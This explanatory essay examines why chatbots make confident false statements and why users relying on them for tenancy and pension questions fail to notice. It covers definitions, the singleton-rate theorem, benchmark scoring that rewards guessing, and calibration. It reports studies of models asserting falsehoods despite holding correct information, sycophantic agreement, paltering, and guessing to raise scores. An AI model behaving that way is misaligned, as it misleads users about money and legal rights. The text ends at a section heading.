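# Confident false statements from chatbots, and why users who rely on them for legal and financial advice fail to notice

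## What counts as a hallucination, and what counts as failing to notice one

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write emails and plan trips, and also to ask about leases, debts, taxes and pensions. Some of the answers contain false statements, written as fluently and confidently as the true ones. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. It usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, so it matters both how the false statement arises and why the reader doesn't notice it. Legal and financial questions illustrate both. A person who asks about a tenancy or a pension usually does not know the right answer, and a mistake can make them miss a deadline or lose a good part of their savings.

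### How a chatbot produces an answer

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, which generates text in tokens (words or fragments of words). At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Since the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers on different attempts. No step checks the text against the facts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, treats false output as a natural result of the design, because a system that approximates the statistics of its training text can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements.

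Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining they adjust it until its predictions closely match a very large body of text. The result can continue almost any passage, though for statistical reasons it would make some errors even if the training text had none. In post-training they train it further to answer as an assistant should, commonly by having people rate or compare answers and then making the preferred kind more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training removes some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but not all. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and asked for a date only if the model had it, its three answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

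Many chatbots can also search the web. The software adds the pages it finds to the text that the model continues, so the model can draw on them as well as its training. This helps a good deal with questions of plain fact, but the model still generates the answer token by token and can misstate their contents.

### The definition and its neighbors

A hallucination is a plausible statement in a language model's answer that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by its source. The definition excludes garbled text, which nobody would believe, and short stories that the user asked for.

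The phrase "false, or unsupported by its source" joins two older meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. In summarization it came to mean anything the document did not support, even if true, and it was later extended to factual error in general. These meanings can conflict. Suppose a user supplies a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the chatbot replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A researcher who studies summarization might count that as a hallucination, but one who studies general knowledge would not.

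Liu and colleagues resolve the conflict by making the evaluator state the standard of truth in advance. The evaluator names a reference *W* (a document, a database, the law of a country), the part of it that the model could see, and a policy *P* for cases where sources disagree. The evaluator then splits the answer into single claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. An answer hallucinates with respect to *W* and *P* if at least one of its claims is false. This is a little narrower than the definition above, because a claim that the reference leaves open counts as unknown rather than as a hallucination. Under either definition, an evaluator has to settle what a statement should agree with before calling it a hallucination.

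Several other failures look much the same to the user. A lie, for example, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could ever lie in this sense, but part of the question can be measured. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability that a model gave to a statement in a multiple-choice test, which the paper calls the model's internal belief, with whether the model asserted the statement to a user. If the assertions follow the probabilities and the probabilities are wrong, the falsehood resembles an honest mistake. If the two are negatively correlated, it resembles a lie. If they are only weakly correlated, the paper calls this indifference to truth, which it measures as 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation.

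The researchers then compared the original version of Llama-3-8b, a small model, with one trained further in an earlier study to please users. Both versions advised shoppers in a simulated store. When given information that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, the original still claimed in 11.8 percent of cases that the product had it, and the retrained version did so in 67.9 percent. When given no information about the feature, they made the claim in 20.9 and 84.5 percent of cases. The researchers found that the model's internal probabilities had not become confused to the same degree. The model is old and the training aimed at immediate satisfaction, so these percentages cannot be assumed to hold for chatbots in 2026. But the model made false claims even when it had the correct information, so missing information is not the only cause of false answers. A user who sees only the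 answer cannot tell whether the model had the correct information.

An answer that gives last year's tax allowance as this year's is false and meets the definition, but the same figure would be true if the answer gave the correct year. Outdated facts are an awkward case because a real page somewhere still supports them.

With a misread source the right information was available and the answer departs from it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company's revenue missed forecasts and the summary has the revenue exceeding them. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the material in the conversation itself, and they use "extrinsic" for statements that clash with the outside world or the training data. (Some use "extrinsic" more loosely, for anything the source cannot confirm.)

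Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, differs from hallucination in that the content comes from the user. A tenant who writes "surely my landlord can't charge me for the carpet" may get agreement whatever the law is. That agreement is sycophantic even if the tenant is right, and it is also a hallucination if the tenant is wrong.

An honest guess states its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues compare "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A model with poor information about the date would be bluffing if it gave the first answer. Liu and colleagues also distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true", and they exclude the hedged claim from their test unless it includes a number, such as 70 percent, that evidence could refute. Whether such numbers match the share of correct answers is a separate question,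 called calibration.

### The rival words

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) was early in arguing that a better metaphor would help academics and the public understand these systems. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) explains that in psychiatry, confabulations are false memories that fill gaps, and that patients typically believe them and don't mean to deceive. Applied to a chatbot, the word therefore suggests gap-filling without malice. NIST adopted "confabulation" for confidently presented false content in general, and noted the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. The same objection applies to "confabulation", since it also began as a description of patients.

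*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" in a narrower and more useful sense, for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighboring one. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because they were in its training data. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can expose a confabulation, but not a consistent error.

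The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech made without regard to whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that lying and hallucinating both require some concern with truth, and that language models have none. At a minimum, they say, the output is "soft" bullshit, which involves no intent to mislead. They suggest more cautiously that it may be "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to. Frankfurt held that bullshit need not be false (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*), so the label covers a chatbot's correct answers as well as its wrong ones and does not help a user tell them apart. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the critique has implausible implications and that its rhetoric is counterproductive in education.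 *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) rejects "hallucination", "lying" and "bullshit" alike because they presuppose perception, belief or motive.

The critics' objection to the metaphor is reasonable, but the word is now established, and Liu and colleagues call any attempt to ban it unrealistic. It does little harm as long as people use it to describe a chatbot's statement without implying a mental state.

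### Four answers that test the definition

Carol is an invented user, and the legal and pension rules in her story are invented too. Over several months she has asked the same chatbot forty questions about emails and travel. All forty answers satisfied her, meaning that she used them and knows of nothing that went wrong, but nobody checked them. Now she has legal and financial questions. She wants to know how to get a €1,200 deposit back from her former landlord and how to take €10,000 out of her pension before retirement age.

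If the chatbot's answer on the deposit cites a court case in which a tenant won double the sum, and no such case exists, the citation is a hallucination by anyone's definition. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Professionals also fail to notice invented cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people use AI advice and reports that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings with fabricated citations.

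Suppose instead the answer is "Your landlord must return the deposit within 14 days." That is the law in a neighboring country, but Carol's own country allows two months. Whether the sentence is true depends on which country's law we check it against. If Carol named her country, the answer is clearly false. If she didn't, it is still false, because "your" makes it a claim about her landlord. If the answer had named the neighboring country, it would have been true but useless to her.

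Suppose the pension rule lets savers with ten years of contributions withdraw early without a penalty, and Carol has typed that she has seven. The answer states the rule correctly but concludes that she can withdraw without a penalty. That conclusion is itself a false claim that contradicts what Carol typed, and one false claim is enough to count the answer as a hallucination. The definition used by Blanchard and colleagues also covers this case, since it includes plausible output that is unfaithful to the "decision context". Farquhar and colleagues would classify the error differently, because they separate failures of reasoning from confabulation.

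The hardest case to classify is an answer that contains no false sentence. Carol's chatbot tells her, "Savers may withdraw up to €10,000 before retirement age", which is correct, but the rule does not apply to pensions from a former employer, such as hers. Liang and colleagues use the word "paltering" for a true statement that misleads by omission, such as describing a fund's "strong returns" without mentioning its high risks. They classify it as neither hallucination nor sycophancy. Strictly, paltering involves an intention to mislead, so the word fits a chatbot only loosely. Under Liu and colleagues' test, the result depends on how the evaluator splits the answer into claims. They will mark it true if they take the words literally, but false if they read it as implying that Carol herself may withdraw the money.

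The stricter reading seems better, because almost any short answer about the law omits something, and a definition that included every omission would count nearly every such answer as a hallucination. The drawback is that a count of hallucinations will exclude the true answer Carol received, even though she loses as much money by it as she would by a false one.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

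Saying that Carol "noticed" the error could mean several things, which Blanchard and colleagues separate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and they distinguish attempting a check from finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision or action. A person can fail at any of these while managing the others.

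Carol fails at skepticism if she reads the 14-day answer, finds it clear and sensible, and writes to her landlord the same evening without considering that it might be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe two things that can prompt a reader to doubt an answer. Something in it may look odd, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that certain types of answers, such as those about policy provisions or figures, are wrong more often or do more harm when they are. Carol knew nothing about deposits that conflicted with the answer, so only the second, more general kind of caution could have helped her. It is unknown whether people are more cautious about some subjects than others, because none of the studies in the review varied the subject.

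Now suppose she does have doubts and searches for "landlord return deposit 14 days". She finds an official page that gives the same limit, but it is the neighboring government's page. She has tried to check the answer, missed the error, and is probably more confident than before.

A user can also fail at the last step. In our invented example, Carol reads on her pension provider's website that savers with under ten years of contributions pay a penalty. She hesitates, but the chatbot's answer was definite and the form is already complete, so she sends it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which similar behavior appeared. C. Liu, Q. Zhou and others (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses and logged how 77 people used them for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. Accepting misinformation despite hesitation was one of the habits that marked the most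 overreliant users. Users can also wrongly reject a correct answer, so the goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Most experiments record only this last step. Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance in some form, but few measured skepticism directly. When a participant acts on a wrong answer, researchers can't tell from that alone whether she never doubted it, checked it badly, or doubted it and went ahead. These failures need different remedies. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might have stopped Carol from writing to her landlord that evening, but it would not have helped in the case where she had already found the right page and sent the form anyway.

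## Why language models produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation of errors such as DeepSeek-V3's wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements even if its training text contains none. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues support the pretraining claim with a mathematical proof, and the benchmark claim with a review of ten benchmarks and an argument about incentives. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

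### Generating a statement and judging one

Producing only true statements, about people's birthdays for example, is in a sense harder than deciding whether a given statement is true, because a program that does so has in effect rejected every false statement it could have produced. Kalai and colleagues express this idea as an inequality by using the language model itself to judge whether statements are true.

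They start with all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then they construct a test. Half of its items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. To judge an item, they look up the probability that the model gives to that statement. A probability above a cutoff counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything else as a verdict of "error". The cutoff is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, so it equals the probability each error would have if the model spread all its output evenly over the errors. They then prove that

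err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the generation error rate, meaning the probability that the model produces an error.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate, meaning the share of the test that the model's probabilities put on the wrong side of the cutoff ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
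- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does.

The factor of two arises because true statements and errors each make up half of the test. An error that the model's probabilities misclassify as true has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. True statements have half the weight in the test that they have in the training text, so if those misclassified as errors make up 10 percent of the test, they make up 20 percent of the training text. A calibrated model devotes the same 20 percent of its output to statements below the cutoff. Little of that output can be true statements, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors.

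In an invented example of the bound, there are 10 equally common true statements and 1,000 plausible false ones, but the training text includes only eight of the true ones. The model gives each of those eight a probability of 10 percent. If it is calibrated, it leaves 20 percent for statements it has not seen. Nothing distinguishes the two missing truths from the 1,000 errors, so it spreads that 20 percent evenly over all 1,002, at about 0.02 percent each. Only the eight statements it has seen are above the cutoff of 0.1 percent, so the two missing truths are wrongly rejected, and they make up 10 percent of the test. The bound is therefore 2 × 10 − 1 = 19 percent, and the model's actual error rate is just under 20 percent.

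The bound would mean little if δ were large, but Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect δ to be small. If the statements above the cutoff had too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve the model's fit to its training text, and pretraining normally produces such simple improvements. Post-training often increases δ, so the bound describes base models, which have had only pretraining.

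### Facts that the training text mentions once

The inequality becomes more concrete for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a thousand of them does not help a model predict the next one.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is then 20 percent, and a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, assuming people come up in the questions as often as they do in the kind of text the model learned from.

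A model could memorize the facts that appear only once in its training text, but counting them helps estimate how much the text leaves out. Alan Turing devised the method, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, 200 birthdays that appear once, out of 1,000, suggest that about a fifth of the birthdays a user might ask for are missing from the training text. For those, the model can do no better than pick one of 365 dates.

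Answering "I don't know" would avoid the error, and it is a valid response under the theorem. But a calibrated base model gives such answers only about as often as they appear in its training text, and they rarely appear in place of a date in obituaries and biographies.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

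where sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays that number is 364, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. The term with *N* is a margin for chance. At *N* = 1,000 it comes to about 2.4, larger than any error rate could be, so the example with 200 birthdays illustrates the ratio and proves nothing about so small a text. At 100 million examples the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points, and a singleton rate of 20 percent guarantees an error rate of about 18 percent, less δ. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model does hardly worse than the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher floor from these assumptions.

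An earlier version of the result did not include prompts or abstentions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrated it with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. A model that predicts equally well but writes whole sentences about who ate what and where will write mostly false ones. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of those it generates.

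The theorem makes the model's task easier by assuming that the training text contains no errors, that the questions resemble that text, and that each fact can be worded in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also applies only when the facts are arbitrary, each right answer has many wrong alternatives, and the model is roughly calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is anything the source of the documents contains, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate, in this sense, whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

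The theorem suggests that, for legal and financial questions, how often a rule appears in the training data matters a good deal. The time limit for returning a deposit is probably on hundreds of pages, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an error about it. The withdrawal rule of one employer's pension scheme, however, may be in only one of the documents the developer collected, or in none.

The theorem does less to explain invented citations. Kalai and Vempala observe that even an article nobody cites tends to appear in several places, such as its author's CV and publication indexes. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent such references and suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, because the model must store much besides titles. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its academic references on topics with a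 broad scientific consensus. That fits the idea that models invent less when material is well covered, although it is one result and consensus is not quite the same as repetition.

### Causes other than missing facts

A model can also make errors because it is the wrong kind for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. When completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it can't distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

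Modern models have subtler versions of this weakness. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (trained to write out intermediate steps before answering), spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Neither model lacked a relevant fact, and the better model avoided the error. A chatbot that miscounts the days to a legal deadline may be making a similar mistake, which training on more legal text would not fix.

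The training text contains errors, which a base model may repeat. Post-training removes some of them, but a mistaken belief about tenants' rights that circulates on forums has nothing to distinguish it from correct advice. Models also make errors on questions unlike anything in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be unlikely to appear in training text and may lead some models to answer incorrectly. Finally, some problems are too hard for any computer, such as decrypting a message without the key, and a model that answers anyway will almost always be wrong.

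These causes can occur together, and a user can't tell which of them produced a given false statement. In every case, "I don't know" would have been an honest answer.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know." For example, guessing a random date for someone's birthday earns an average of about 1/365 of a point.

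Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain, so it gets a higher score. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will keep B, and one who trains a model on the same scoring will directly teach it to guess as B does.

The remedy they propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

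*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At *t* = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
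| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a chatbot has an 80 percent chance of being right about Carol's deposit, it should answer when the confidence threshold is 75 percent and abstain when it is 90 percent. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always answer.

Negative marking is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that benchmarks should state the threshold openly, and that the change should be made to the benchmarks developers already compete on. They think a separate hallucination test would do little while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task.

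"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks as of mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. They come from two popular leaderboards, plus SWE-bench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with some factual errors, so even on WildBench an abstention may score below a hallucination. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

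*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four benchmarks, including MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and GSM8K (a set of school math problems), and finds that none gives credit for abstaining. It adds that on a question with four options, a blind guess is worth a quarter of a point on average, so guessing beats abstaining even for a model with no information. On an open question, a blind guess is worth practically nothing, so the incentive to guess depends on the model having some idea of the answer.

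The clearest numbers come from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes how OpenAI sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA in the post that accompanied their paper.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

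The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy. But it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model, and only about a quarter of the answers it attempted were right, compared with nearly half for the newer model. A penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With the 3-point penalty, both models score lower than a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, although they might have answered less often if their instructions had stated the penalty.

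The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can conceal, but not that scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Training a model to reason before answering doesn't seem to determine whether it guesses, either. OpenAI found that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than comparable models without that training, and suggested that reasoning might help them recognize what they didn't know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined almost none.

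### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, though several writers have argued for it and the paper's title seems to support it. Their lower bound on hallucination applies to calibrated models, and post-training can reduce hallucination by giving up some calibration.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the point with a deliberately trivial example. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the bound because the program's output would look nothing like ordinary text, which makes it badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

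This settles the logical question but is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would use that program as a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which scoring then increases. The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A program can avoid hallucination if it is allowed to decline any number of questions, but one that has to be useful on almost any subject will probably still make some errors.

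Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, and that no incentive can remove it. A transformer has to continue the text. Its probabilities reflect how words occur together, and in the paper's view nothing in those probabilities amounts to knowing or not knowing. On this view, "I don't know" is also a pattern that the model reproduces when the context resembles text it was trained on. As evidence, they offer their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers on their test datasets.

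Some of this criticism does not apply to the paper, half of which is about errors that pretraining causes regardless of incentives. A model that has to produce text can also still abstain by writing "I don't know". Whether it can abstain on the right questions depends on whether anything inside it distinguishes the ones it will get right from those it will get wrong. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, from its token probabilities or by asking it further questions. This is evidence against the claim that the model has no usable signal, whether or not one calls that signal knowledge. Kalai and colleagues also argue that recognizing one's limits can be easier than being accurate. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with limited ability has to estimate its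 chance of answering correctly.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that learning to abstain is different from checking a claim against the world. A model can have a strong and consistent signal for something false. Their oracle avoids this only where somebody has already built a reliable database. For a question like Carol's, that database would have to cover her country's tenancy law and her pension scheme's rules.

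### Whether better scoring would be enough

A penalty helps only if the model's decision to answer depends on its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Several experiments have tested whether models respond to such an incentive at all.

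The simplest method is to put the penalty in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated amount, then changed only that amount between prompts. Models also had to state their confidence as a number. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the rate of abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. Scores improved when the researchers later discarded answers with low stated confidence. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer.

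Wu and others (2025) found that leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though they still fell short of the best possible score. The models made better choices about whether to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In one study, an instruction to abstain changed behavior more than the size of the penalty did. In another, an "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions it would otherwise have attempted.

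Training has worked better for a single, fixed level of caution than for a confidence threshold that the user sets. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know" and found that a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the threshold during training and stated it in each prompt. The hallucination rate stayed largely the same at every threshold. These results show that stating the threshold is not enough to produce a model that is best at all thresholds. Such a model may still be possible in principle if the prompt states the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues had suggested.

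Confidence thresholds also face a commercial objection. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that they would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would harm the user experience. The more cautious model in the SimpleQA figures declined 52 percent of the questions, which gives an idea of how often users might go without an answer. Kalai and colleagues' general answer is that errors are worse than abstentions, which is surely right for someone about to miss a legal deadline. But users may not choose the chatbot that declines more often, especially if they can't see which of the other chatbot's answers are wrong.

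*The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that changing a benchmark's scoring directly alters training only when the benchmark is also used as training data. Otherwise, the change works through developers' choices about which model to release, and they may have other reasons to prefer one that always answers. New scoring would remove a reason to build models that guess, but developers would still have to find a training method that makes models abstain more often when they are more likely to be wrong, and accept the drawbacks of using it.

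### What web search removes and what it leaves

Search deals most directly with the missing facts behind the singleton result. If the rules of Carol's pension scheme are on a public page, a chatbot that searches can find them even if they were missing from its training text or changed after training ended. Kalai and Vempala add that consulting a database of facts can help even if it contains nothing beyond the training text, because the model then doesn't have to store everything in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

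They nevertheless deny that search is a cure. Their scoring argument applies to any language model, including one with a search tool, because a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know" when the search finds nothing decisive. The argument is about incentives, and they did not measure how often models with search guess in that situation.

Reasoning errors also remain. A model can find a page that gives the deposit deadline as two months and still miscount the date, and a web page wouldn't help it count the Ds in DEEPSEEK either. The model can also misstate the page. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why this must happen, since software that could check an answer against its source could filter out mismatches. But they note that models do add unsupported claims to summaries and translations, even when told to use only the document provided.

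The page itself may be wrong, out of date or about another country. Some questions have no answer online, because the outcome depends on a contract that only the user has or on a decision no court has yet made. Other questions are ambiguous, and the formal definition of an error in Kalai and colleagues' paper doesn't cover them. If Carol asks about her deposit without naming her country, the best response is to ask where she lives, but right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for that.

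## Why false answers sound as sure as true ones

When Carol's chatbot tells her that her landlord has 14 days to return the deposit, the sentence reads the same whether the model would give that answer almost every time or only four times in ten. Blanchard and colleagues point out that hallucinated answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones. A model often contains some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but most of it never reaches the reader, partly because of how chatbots generate text and partly because of how developers train them.

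### Three meanings of confidence

Internal confidence is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Suppose Carol asked her question 100 times, and 60 of the answers said two months and 40 said 14 days. The model's internal confidence in "14 days" would be 40 percent. The probability of a single token is a poor measure of this confidence because it also depends on wording. The answer could begin with "Your", "The" or "In", so "Your" could have a low probability even if the model were confident about the deposit.

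Stated confidence is what the chatbot writes when asked how sure it is. If Carol asks and gets the reply "95 percent", the software generated that figure in the same way as the rest of its text. It did not look up the 40 percent, so the figure it states may or may not reflect the internal probability. Such figures can still be useful, as they were in the experiment that varied the penalty for wrong answers.

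Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds. "Your landlord must return the deposit within 14 days" sounds certain because it has no "probably" or "I think" in it. In this invented case, Carol reads that sentence, and if she asks how confident the model is, it answers 95 percent. But if she asked her original question many times, the model would give the 14-day answer less than half the time.

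### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. About 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be right. Researchers can apply this test to the model's internal confidence or to the confidence it states.

Suppose Carol asks ten questions, the chatbot states 90 percent confidence in every answer, and six of the answers are right. Its confidence is 30 percentage points higher than its accuracy, so it is overconfident. Ten answers is a small sample, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated model would get six or fewer right only about 1 percent of the time if the questions are unrelated.

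With more data, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and measure the gap in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If the chatbot also gave Carol ten answers at 60 percent confidence and six of those were right, the second group would have no gap. The error over all twenty answers would be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

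*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models' confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. It measured confidence as the probability each model gave to the option it chose. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96 percent, 93 percent of them were right. When the older GPT-3.5 gave its answers a similar probability, only 55 percent were right.

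A chatbot can be well calibrated without helping a user identify which answers are wrong. If it had stated 60 percent for each of Carol's ten answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but she still couldn't have told which four to reject. Another measure, the Brier score, takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

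| Confidence in the ten answers (six right, four wrong) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six right ones, 10% for the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last row would help Carol by far the most, even though its calibration is worse than that of the row above. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case of the same problem. When the researchers trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, the error fell almost to zero, but the model was close to guessing at random and got only 25 percent right.

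Calibration also depends on the questions asked. A model whose confidence is accurate for trivia may be badly overconfident about pension rules, and an average over both would hide this.

### Reading uncertainty from repeated answers

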